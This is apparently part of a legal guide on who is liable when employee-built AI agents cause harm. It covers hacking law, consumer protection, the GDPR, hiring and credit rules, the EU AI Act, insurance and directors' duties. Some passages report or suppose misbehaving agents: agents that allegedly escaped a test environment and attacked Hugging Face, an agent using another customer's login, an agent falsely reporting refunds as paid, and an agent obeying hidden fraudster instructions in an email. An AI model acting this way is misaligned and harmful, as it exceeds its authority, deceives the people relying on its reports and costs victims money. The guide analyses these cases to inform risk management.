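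The usual objection to strict liability is that it would discourage useful automation. Hinojosa, who defends chatbot liability under existing agency law, replies that innovation doesn't deserve a subsidy if it works only by shifting costs to consumers. This reply is less persuasive for suppliers because, unlike airline passengers, they can negotiate over who bears the loss. Strict liability could also encourage companies to choose the more dangerous option. If a human clerk would have made 15 harmful mistakes a year without being negligent, and the agent makes two, a company that pays only for the agent's mistakes has a reason to keep the clerk.

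## Laws an agent can break on outside platforms, personal data and regulated decisions

Contract and negligence claims need a person or business that wants to enforce a deal or recover a loss, but regulators can act without such a claimant. For example, a company can break data protection law by sending personal data to the wrong service, even if nobody misuses the data. An agent that pays invoices could do this every morning, and its builder might not notice because the invoices are still paid on time.

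Only a few of these laws apply to the accounts-payable agent as the analyst first built it. More can apply if the analyst gives it a new tool or a colleague copies it for a different job.

### Logging in to another company's website

Suppose the pump supplier stops emailing invoices and puts them on a customer portal. The analyst gives the agent a browser tool and the company's portal password, and the agent logs in every morning to download the invoices. The portal's terms of use ban automated tools, but the analyst accepted the terms without reading them.

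The main American law here is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking statute. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the supplier would have to prove that the company intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The cost of investigating counts towards the $5,000, so 40 hours of work at $125 an hour would be enough. Unauthorised access can also be a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison if the motive was commercial gain.

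In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided *Amazon v. Perplexity*. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose AI assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorised to use the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

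Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and a district court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that the judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a Ninth Circuit case about a company that used Facebook members' accounts with their permission but against Facebook's wishes.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction because it thought Amazon was unlikely to win. When a user asks the assistant to shop, it sends Perplexity screenshots of the browser on the user's computer. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site, which the user's computer carries out. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, whereas Power Ventures' own systems had triggered messages on Facebook. The court therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed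 Amazon's computers, and that the assistant couldn't have done so in the legal sense because it was "a tool, not a person".

The ruling is narrow. The court said it was deciding only what "access" means under the CFAA on the facts before it, not whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It applied the same reasoning to California's version of the statute. The court also ruled at a preliminary stage, so Amazon could still win with better evidence. Cooley adds that the result could change if an AI company controlled its agent more closely or if its servers contacted the website directly.

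The ruling protects toolmakers, but an employer whose staff run agents is in the user's position. The court had no reason to consider whether an employee's access is also the employer's, because Amazon's customers were shopping for themselves. The CFAA applies to companies as well as individuals. The analyst is downloading the company's invoices through the company's account, so the company would struggle to argue that only the analyst had accessed the portal. If the agent is a script on a company server, that server contacts the portal directly, and the company is both the toolmaker and the user.

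The supplier would still have to show that the access was unauthorised, even though it gave the company a login. In *Power Ventures* the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms of use doesn't by itself violate the CFAA. Power Ventures lost because it kept accessing Facebook after Facebook had told it in writing to stop. The accounts-payable agent could make the same mistake without anyone noticing. If the supplier sends its warning to the shared mailbox, the agent might open the email, find no invoice in it and log in again the next morning.

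The supplier could also sue for breach of its terms. A footnote in the *Amazon* opinion preserves Amazon's right to regulate its users through terms of service. In an earlier dispute, the data company hiQ won a preliminary appeal over whether the CFAA barred it from collecting public LinkedIn profiles. A court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and in 2022 hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. A pump supplier would more likely close the account. The analyst can avoid either outcome by getting the supplier's written permission before connecting the agent.

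### Access that nobody intended

Now suppose the portal rejects the company's password, and the agent, without being told to, uses another customer's login that it found in an old email. The CFAA requires intentional access, and it isn't clear whose intention would count.

At a Senate hearing on rogue AI, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm agreed that an agent's actions aren't independent of its creators but argued that hacking laws are poorly suited to holding those creators liable (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Congress is drafting bills on the subject, while the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules.

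On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general brought such a lawsuit under older and broader laws, suing OpenAI over agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law.

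According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models during testing and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped the test environment. Hundreds of agents then allegedly attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that about 700 agents allegedly carried out some 17,600 actions, a total that matches Hugging Face's reconstruction of its logs.

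The unfair competition law doesn't require proof that OpenAI intended the attack. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, and that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls it didn't apply. The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from those practices, and $2,500 for each proven violation of the unfair competition law.

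OpenAI responded that California's suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court had ruled on the allegations when EconoTimes reported on them the next day.

An employer is unlikely to face a public nuisance claim over one invoice agent, since a public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people. The unfair competition claim is more relevant because that law covers ordinary businesses. If a court treated each of 1,000 misleading emails to Californians as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding incident details from investigators, and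 an employer that kept no record of its agent's actions would have little to give them.

### Consumer protection and "rogue" agents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a similar federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. The ban covers most businesses, and a statement can be deceptive even if the company didn't mean to mislead anyone.

Suppose a colleague copies the accounts-payable agent to pay refunds to customers. The payment tool fails one night, but the agent records the payments as complete and emails 300 customers to say their money is on its way. Another breach could be harder to spot because the company's lawyers may never hear about it. If the privacy notice they wrote promises to share customer data only with listed service providers, a builder breaks that promise by connecting the customer database to a personal AI subscription.

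At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objected to describing agents as if they were people, calling it an attempt to shield companies from liability. In remarks quoted by Zweifel-Keegan, he said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

That comparison is less convincing when an agent does something nobody requested, which is usually what people mean by "rogue". But in a deception case, the FTC can ask what the company's customers were told and whether a reasonable customer would have been misled, without deciding whether the agent acted independently.

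In 2024 Ferguson opposed an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. He objected to punishing the maker of a general tool for what other people might do with it, and the FTC later cancelled its order against Rytr. An employer can't use Ferguson's argument to defend an agent it runs itself.

Ferguson also said at a conference that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan concludes that detailed logs are now a de facto federal standard. That reads too much into the remark, which doesn't bind anyone. Keeping detailed logs is still sound advice, because a company can't correct 300 misleading emails if it doesn't know who received them.

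The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually seeks an order, often lasting 20 years, and each violation of that order can cost more than $50,000.

### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies established in the EU and to many outside it that sell to people there. It covers information about identifiable living people. That includes a sole trader's bank account and the name of the clerk who sends an invoice, but usually not a large supplier's company bank account.

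Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For the accounts-payable agent, that is the employer. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a regulator can fine a company for a breach by anyone acting in the course of its business, even if management didn't know. The regulator must still show that the breach was intentional or negligent. In a 2024 case involving the German legal publisher juris, the court held that a company can't avoid paying compensation merely by showing that an employee ignored its instructions. An AI policy therefore gives the company limited protection, as it does with vicarious liability. An employee who takes the data for private purposes may become a controller in their own right.

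#### Security

A controller must protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk. In a compensation claim after a leak, the company has to prove that its measures were adequate, although the leak alone doesn't prove otherwise. The Court of Justice held this in 2023, after hackers stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency. An employer would struggle to prove its measures were adequate if its agent could open payroll, read email from strangers and write to any address. It may also have to report the leak to a regulator. The maximum fine for poor security is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

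A company can breach the GDPR without leaking any data, because it must have a contract with certain protections when an outside firm processes personal data on its behalf. A builder who links a work mailbox to a personal AI account has probably done so without that contract.

#### Purpose

A company must collect data for specified purposes and generally can't reuse it for incompatible ones. Suppose a manager discovers that the agent can open payroll records and asks it which colleagues have stopped working overtime, hoping to guess who is about to resign. The company collected those records to pay people, but each lookup uses a valid login, so the payroll system doesn't flag them as unusual. Breaking this rule carries the higher maximum fine, €20 million or 4% of turnover.

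A narrower login would prevent this. The company should also restrict what the agent does with data it legitimately reads. An invoice agent may need a sole trader's address to identify the supplier, but it does not need to copy the address into a marketing list.

#### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's examples are refusing an online credit application and recruiting without human involvement. A company can make such decisions in limited cases, such as with the person's explicit consent, but must usually let the person obtain human intervention and challenge the result. The UK's version of the rule now allows more automated decisions, subject to safeguards.

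Matching an invoice normally wouldn't fall under the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions, but rejecting a job applicant would. Having a person approve the result doesn't necessarily avoid those restrictions. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision if a lender relied on it heavily. A recruiter who approves every rejection an agent suggests, without reading the applications, is in a similar position to that lender. The reviewer needs the time, information and authority to disagree with the agent.

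The United States has no equivalent general law. California's privacy law comes closest, and it covers employees and business contacts as well as consumers. From 1 January 2027, its rules will require covered businesses that make automated hiring or lending decisions to give notice and, with some exceptions, a chance to opt out.

### Hiring

An HR colleague could turn the accounts-payable agent into a recruiting agent in an afternoon by replacing invoices with job applications and purchase orders with job descriptions. The new agent would read and score each application, then send rejections to low-scoring candidates.

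Federal laws, including Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, bar American employers from discriminating against job applicants. Title VII covers race, sex, religion and other characteristics. Under the rule on disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, unless the practice is job-related and necessary. For example, an agent that marks down gaps in employment may reject a higher share of women than men, because women more often take time off to raise children.

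Under a long-standing federal rule of thumb, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate usually raises suspicion of discrimination. Suppose the agent shortlists 60 of 200 men (30%) and 20 of 100 women (20%). The women's rate is two thirds of the men's, which is below that threshold. The figures might still not be enough to win a case, because with numbers this small the gap is about 1.8 standard deviations, and courts often look for two. The HR colleague who reads one plausible score at a time would not see the pattern.

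Remedies include back pay, and for intentional discrimination an applicant can also receive up to $300,000 in other damages, depending on the employer's size. A 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, but applicants can still sue.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's software and was rejected each time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in *Mobley v. Workday*. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, in the legal sense, because they had delegated part of their hiring to its software. In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants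 aged 40 and over.

These rulings suggest that a vendor can be liable alongside an employer, though they didn't decide whether Workday's software discriminates. An employer whose own staff built the recruiting agent may have no comparable vendor to share liability, because the general-purpose model's supplier never agreed to screen applicants.

State and city laws add separate duties:

| Place | What the employer must do or avoid |
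|---|---|
| Illinois, since January 2026 | Tell people when it uses AI in employment decisions, and avoid uses that have a discriminatory effect |
| California, since October 2025 | Avoid discriminatory automated systems, and keep their decision data for four years |
| New York City | Obtain an independent bias audit before using certain hiring tools, publish a summary and notify candidates |
| Texas, since January 2026 | Avoid using AI with the intent to discriminate; a disparate impact alone isn't enough |
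| Colorado, from January 2027 | Give notice of automated systems used in important decisions, and explain adverse results |

Colorado's law replaces a broader 2024 act that never took effect. New York City's law is the easiest to break unknowingly, because an employer can violate it without treating anyone unfairly. Each day without an audit is a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $500 for the first and $1,500 for each later one. An agent that screens candidates unnoticed for 30 days could cost the employer up to $44,000 for the missing audit alone ($500 + 29 × $1,500).

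### Credit

Finance staff may also adapt the agent to decide which customers get 30 days to pay and which must pay upfront. Letting a customer pay later is a form of credit, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in business credit as well as consumer loans.

The act also requires lenders to explain refusals. A lender must generally notify consumers within 30 days and either state the specific reasons or tell them they can ask for the reasons. For trade credit between businesses, the company must tell the customer its decision within a reasonable time and give written reasons if the customer asks for them within 60 days.

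An agent could breach this duty by giving a plausible reason that had no effect on the result, such as a short trading history. A safer design calculates the decision from fixed criteria and takes the stated reason from the same calculation. A customer who sues individually can recover up to $10,000 in punitive damages on top of their actual loss.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems by what people use them for. It can apply to a company outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. Its list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants and judging an individual's creditworthiness, but not matching invoices. Some narrow preparatory tasks are exempt, but a system that profiles individuals never is. An agent that ranks applicants would therefore almost certainly be high-risk.

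A company that deploys a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. The company must also tell employees before using the system on them, and tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them.

Providers have much heavier duties. They must manage risks throughout the system's life, document and test it, assess whether it meets the act's requirements, and register it. A company can become a provider by changing the purpose of a general tool so that it becomes high-risk. The HR colleague could do this without programming, by giving a general office assistant instructions for ranking applicants, and may think of the result as just a saved prompt.

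The company would then have to document a system whose underlying model it can't inspect. The original supplier normally has to cooperate with the new provider, unless it has clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. A company should check the supplier's terms before it lets anyone build a hiring agent, and should probably buy a specialised product if the terms exclude that use.

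Amendments in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, but other parts of the act already apply:

| Start date | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including most systems that infer employees' emotions at work |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 | High-risk uses such as hiring and personal credit |
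| 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 | High-risk AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as toys |

The ban on inferring emotions is an immediate concern. A manager who builds an agent to rate how stressed colleagues sound in recorded calls could break it, even if the aim is to support their welfare. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for breaking the ban, and €15 million or 3% for breaching the high-risk and transparency duties. In each case, the higher of the two amounts applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones.

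The transparency duty may affect even an ordinary accounts-payable agent. The duty falls on providers, and a company can be a provider if it builds a system for its own use under its own name. A supplier's clerk who gets an email signed "Accounts Payable" has no obvious way to know that software wrote it. Whether every automated email counts as direct interaction is debatable, but the company can easily add a line disclosing the agent.

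Even with the delay to the high-risk rules, a private company's system already in use on 2 December 2027 is exempt only until someone significantly changes its design. Builders often adjust their agents, and a change that seems minor to them, such as adding a tool that rejects applicants automatically, could end the exemption.

### Defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, even if nobody proves the manufacturer was at fault. It now treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and the rules cover products that go on the market or into service after that date.

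The directive won't cover most harm from internal agents, mainly because it limits the kinds of loss people can claim for. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a supplier not receiving its $4,800, or a privacy breach or discrimination by itself. A deletion like the one at PocketOS wouldn't be covered either, at least for the car rental companies, because they used the data for business.

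A company can be liable as a manufacturer even for an agent it only uses internally, because the definition of a manufacturer includes a business that makes a product for its own use. If a warehouse employee builds an agent that opens and closes the loading doors, and it closes one on a visiting driver, the driver could claim for the injury even though the company never sold the agent.

The directive also covers agents that a company gives to its customers. If the analyst's agent becomes a free app for filing household bills and permanently deletes a customer's family photographs, the customer could claim for the lost data. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company does not. An app that began as one employee's experiment may have no test results to disclose.

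## How the loss is divided among employee, vendor, insurer and directors

A company that has paid an outsider for its agent's mistake will want to know who else has to contribute. Suppose a construction firm emails a $600,000 invoice to the company's shared mailbox. The accounts-payable agent follows hidden instructions in an earlier email from a fraudster and replaces the firm's bank details with the fraudster's. The payment goes to the fraudster, who empties the account before anyone notices. The company still owes the construction firm, so it pays a second $600,000. All amounts in this example are illustrative.

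The company's bank probably won't reimburse it. Under the American commercial code, a customer generally bears the loss from a payment order it authorised, and this order came through the company's own login. The receiving bank can usually rely on the account number even if the name doesn't match. The company would be better off if the agent had confused two suppliers, because it could demand the money back from the supplier paid by mistake.

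### Recovering money from the employee

The company can usually discipline or dismiss the analyst, but getting money from the analyst is much harder. In California, the company may have to pay the analyst instead.

Section 2802 of California's Labor Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, makes employers repay staff for necessary losses that result directly from doing their jobs. If the construction firm also sued the analyst personally, the company would normally have to cover the analyst's legal costs and any damages. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *Litigating California Wage & Hour Class and PAGA Actions*, litigation over this section was for more than sixty years almost entirely about losses caused by third parties. Breaking the AI policy wouldn't necessarily end the analyst's right to repayment, because California courts use much the same test to decide whether an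 employee was doing the job as they use for vicarious liability.

Employers must also cover losses that staff suffer because of the employer's own "want of ordinary care", as Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) notes. That could help the analyst if IT let the agent edit bank details without asking why the agent needed to.

A different rule covers the company's own $600,000. An employee guilty of "a culpable degree of negligence" is liable to the employer for the damage, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes § 2865* (2026). It is unclear how careless an employee must be to meet that standard, but ordinary mistakes probably don't qualify. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Deductions* explains that the state's courts treat losses from simple negligence, such as dropping a tray of dishes or accepting a bad check, as a cost of doing business, so an employer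 can't take them out of wages. State wage orders appear to allow deductions for dishonest, wilful or grossly negligent acts, but the department warns that an employer who relies on this exception may still break the law.

The employer can sue the analyst instead. Its case would be weak if IT had approved the agent, and stronger if the analyst had switched off an approval gate after a warning. Even if the employer won, an analyst earning $80,000 a year would owe $600,000, or seven and a half years' gross pay.

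French law protects employees more clearly. Service-Public's *Dismissal for simple, serious or serious misconduct*, a French government guide, describes three grades of misconduct. An ordinary error can be a simple fault, which sometimes justifies dismissal with notice and severance pay. An employee dismissed for serious misconduct (*faute grave*) gets neither. The employer can claim damages only for the gravest kind, *faute lourde*, and must prove that the employee intended to harm it. CMS's *La faute lourde* explains that a harmful act isn't enough. Its main example is a sales manager who diverted business and took secret commissions.

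Cour de cassation (2017) concerned a lorry driver who had knowingly driven for a month without a valid licence. The driver's medical certificate had expired, and the employer had asked twice in writing to see the licence. The lower court upheld the driver's dismissal for serious misconduct and awarded the employer €2,500. France's highest civil court struck out the award because the lower court had found nothing that amounted to *faute lourde*. Similarly, a company might be able to dismiss an analyst who ignored two written reminders to register an agent, but it couldn't recover the $600,000 from the analyst.

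English law gives employees less protection. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords allowed an employer to recover damages from a driver who had carelessly injured a colleague. The employer's insurer had brought the claim in the employer's name. British insurers later agreed among themselves not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or acted wilfully.

#### "You are responsible for your agent"

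A company might put this sentence in its AI policy. It is accurate if it means that the builder has to maintain the agent and may face discipline for neglecting it. But employees could reasonably take it to mean that they must pay for any loss the agent causes, which is often wrong.

In California, any agreement by an employee to waive the right to repayment is void, according to Justia's *CA Labor Code § 2804* (2025). French law treats a term that fines employees as unwritten, according to French Business Law's *Article L1331-2 of the French Labour Code*. An employer that imposes such a fine can face a €3,750 penalty, according to LégiSocial. Nor can an employer recover the money simply by calling it compensation. *Contrat de travail* (2009) reports a case in which an employer couldn't make an employee repay the insurance excess after an accident in a company vehicle, despite a clause in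 the contract, because there was no *faute lourde*.

The sentence could also cost the company money by discouraging people from reporting faults. Suppose the bank has a 50% chance of freezing the $600,000 if the analyst reports the error on the day of the payment, but only a 5% chance if the analyst waits a week. The delay would then cost the company an expected $270,000 (0.45 × $600,000), which is probably more than it could collect from the analyst.

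No one has good data on how often builders hide faults for fear of blame. The nearest evidence, on hiding AI use in general, is a 2025 survey of 48,000 people cited by Canale and Soulis. In it, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. People who are already hiding an agent have an obvious reason to keep quiet when it fails.

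American aviation regulators address a similar problem by rewarding prompt reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. A company could offer similar protection to employees who build agents and still dismiss anyone who conceals a loss or steals.

### What the vendor's contract allows

The vendor's standard terms will usually prevent the company from recovering the loss from the vendor, though the company may feel the vendor should pay because its model followed a stranger's instructions.

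OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, make customers responsible for what agents do through its agentic features, including any payments. These features include OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots. Customers decide what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and they must set appropriate limits, review its actions and promptly report payment errors to the bank. They are also solely responsible for how they configure custom versions of ChatGPT and for what they do through connected apps.

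OpenAI and Anthropic both limit how much a business customer can recover from them. The table compares the business contract that OpenAI published in May 2025 with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. OpenAI's cap was still in the version dated January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, an automated archive of companies' terms. The last two rows describe indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses from an outsider's claim.

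| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Service matches its documentation in all material respects | Service and outputs come "as is", with no promise of accuracy |
| Cap on damages | What the customer paid in the 12 months before the event | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities | Indemnities |
| Vendor's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
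| Customer's indemnity | Claims about its applications, its content or use that breaks the contract | Claims about its data or certain prohibited uses |

Suppose the company had paid its vendor $30,000 over the past year. A cap of twelve months' fees would limit its claim to $30,000, or 5% of the loss, leaving $570,000 that it could not recover from the vendor. If the company had been a customer for only three months at the same monthly price, the cap would be $7,500. For a free connector, the same formula would give a cap of zero, even if the connector had caused the error.

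A large customer might have paid more than $600,000 in a year, but the cap is only a maximum, and the company would still have to prove that the vendor broke the contract or was otherwise legally at fault. Anthropic's terms make the customer responsible for judging whether an output is suitable and whether a person should review it first, so a wrong output alone would be a weak basis for a claim. OpenAI's warranty might support a slightly stronger claim. If OpenAI's documentation described a confirmation step before every payment and that step failed, the company could argue that the service hadn't matched the documentation.

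Both contracts also generally exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. If the construction firm stopped work over the missing payment and the warehouse opened late, the company couldn't normally recover the lost sales from either vendor.

Courts don't enforce every limit on a vendor's liability. The limit in Anthropic's contract has no exception for wilful misconduct, but California law governs the contract for most customers outside Europe, and it doesn't let a contract limit damages for wilful injury, as the California Supreme Court confirmed in 2025. That rule wouldn't help a customer who lost money merely because the model acted on a fraudster's email.

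The vendors' indemnities don't cover a misdirected payment, because it isn't an intellectual property claim. Even for intellectual property claims, a customer can lose coverage because of how it set up the agent. OpenAI can refuse to cover a claim over an output if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features, and both vendors exclude claims that arise from combining their services with other companies' products. Almost every office agent combines products this way through its connectors.

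The company's indemnity to OpenAI could add to the loss. If the construction firm sued OpenAI and a court treated the agent as one of the company's applications, the company would have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, and the cap wouldn't apply.

The Australian firm Astris Law points out in *When Your AI Agent Gets It Wrong, Who Carries the Can?* (2026) that a vendor's contract doesn't bind outsiders who never agreed to it. The cap therefore doesn't limit the construction firm's claim against the company. Astris Law also says large customers can sometimes negotiate higher caps and broader indemnities, but customers who click to accept standard terms cannot. Employee-built agents often run under standard terms, and the employee who accepted them may not have had the authority to do so. Anthropic's contract requires the person accepting it to have that authority, and its consumer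 accounts have separate terms.

### Which insurance policies might pay

Most liability insurance won't cover the $600,000, because it pays for claims that others make against the company, and here the company lost its own money. The construction firm does have a claim, but only for a bill the company owed anyway.

| Policy | What it usually covers | The $600,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | The company's own money, lost through theft or fraud | The best chance, often up to a low limit |
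| Cyber | Data breaches, hacking and sometimes payment fraud | Possible, if the policy includes payment fraud |
| Professional liability | Clients' losses from mistakes in the company's services | Unlikely, unless the company pays bills for clients |
| General liability | Injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation | No |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims against managers over how they ran the company | Only if somebody sues them |

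Insurance cover depends on the cause of a loss as well as its amount. If the agent had misread an account number with no fraudster involved, a crime policy would not apply because there would be no crime. Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, gives other examples in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. Losses from an agent leaking its login details fall under cyber insurance, while those from an agent sending a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant fall under professional liability insurance. The law firm Fenwick says that insurers used to handle AI risks implicitly through such policies, but now increasingly write explicit cover or exclusions.

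#### Crime cover and the telephone call

American courts have disagreed about whether crime policies cover a company that pays a fraudster by mistake. In *American Tooling Center v. Travelers* (2018), a manufacturer sent about $834,000 to someone posing as a supplier, and a federal appeals court held that the manufacturer's computer fraud cover applied. In *Aqua Star v. Travelers*, decided the same year, staff at a seafood importer entered a fraudster's bank details into the company's records. Another appeals court ruled for the insurer because the policy excluded losses from data entered by a "natural person" with authority to use the system.

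An agent isn't a natural person, so that exclusion might not apply to the bank details the agent overwrote. The fraudster's instructions also worked on the software directly, without persuading an employee, so this looks more like computer fraud than either of those cases did. No court appears to have ruled on the point, and insurers can change the wording when the policy is renewed.

Many companies now buy specific cover for payments that somebody tricks them into making. It often has a separate limit of $250,000 or less, and the insurer may require the company to confirm new bank details by telephone. If an agent changes the details without the call that staff had always made, the company might lose its cover.

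If the finance director, unaware of the agent, stated in the insurance application that staff telephone suppliers about every change of bank details, the statement was false. An insurer that relied on it may be able to refuse the claim or cancel the policy.

In the best case, the company recovers $250,000 from its crime insurer and $30,000 from the vendor, leaving a loss of $320,000. If the vendor isn't at fault and the insurer refuses to pay because nobody telephoned, the company bears the whole $600,000. That is the more likely result for the agent as the analyst first built it.

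#### The AI exclusions of January 2026

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. It filed new exclusions for generative AI in many states, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2026 (PropertyCasualty360, 2025).

The broadest exclusion, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for products and completed work. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes their shared definition, which covers any model trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". A language model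 clearly fits this definition, so an agent built on one probably does too.

These exclusions don't affect the $600,000, which general liability insurance wouldn't have covered anyway. They matter if a warehouse agent closes a loading door on a driver, or if the accounts-payable agent tells suppliers that a competitor is bankrupt. Courts often read "arising out of" broadly, so an insurer could refuse such a claim even if an employee's carelessness also contributed to the harm.

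Insurers don't have to use the exclusions. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the AI insurance firm Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but Testudo sells cover to companies that lose it elsewhere. In July 2026, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusions, still didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told the magazine that a policy with no AI exclusion may cover AI risks without mentioning them. She expects some form of exclusion to spread quickly to most kinds of insurance, although competition may make some insurers hesitate. A company should therefore check its policies at every renewal.

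#### Cover written for AI failures

Testudo, Munich Re and Armilla have introduced insurance for generative AI. Independent Agent describes Testudo's policy as covering outsiders' financial losses from negligent errors in AI output, as well as injury, property damage, defamation, intellectual property claims and accidental disclosure of protected information. If the agent emailed one supplier's bank details to another, the policy might cover the resulting claim.

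Testudo's policy might not cover the $600,000, for the same reason that other liability insurance doesn't. It might also not cover agents built by employees. Testudo aims the policy at companies that use vendors' AI systems, and won't yet insure developers and vendors that customise a foundation model for a specific application. An analyst who connects a model to invoices could arguably belong to either group. The company should describe its agents to the insurer and get a written answer on whether they're covered before it relies on the policy.

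Insurers also find the risk from agents hard to price because, as Li explains, the same agent can behave differently from one run to the next and often leaves too thin a record to reconstruct what it did. A company with complete records may therefore be able to negotiate better terms, and would find it easier to prove a claim.

### When directors have to pay

If the company bears most of the loss, its shareholders may ask why the board let an unreviewed agent handle payments. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, they would normally have to sue on the company's behalf, and any damages would go to the company. They would first have to show that asking the board to bring the case would be futile, for example because most directors face a substantial risk of liability themselves.

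The duty of oversight comes from *Caremark* (1996), and the Delaware Supreme Court adopted it in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Shareholders can prove a breach by showing either that the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting and controlling risks, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Either way, shareholders have to prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job and weren't just careless.

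In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a claim against the board of the ice cream maker Blue Bell survived a motion to dismiss. Three people had died after the company's products spread listeria, and the board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety. By contrast, in 2022 a Delaware court dismissed a claim against the directors of the software company SolarWinds. Hackers had used the company's product to reach thousands of customers, and the shareholders alleged that the board hadn't discussed cybersecurity for about two years. The court criticised the board's oversight but found no bad faith, and noted that the shareholders hadn't connected the directors' conduct to a violation of law by the company.

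A claim over one $600,000 payment looks more like SolarWinds than Blue Bell. A claimant would have a better case if internal auditors had twice told the board that unapproved agents were making payments, and the minutes showed that the directors decided to do nothing. The case would be stronger still if the agents were breaking the law, for example by rejecting job applicants without a legally required audit.

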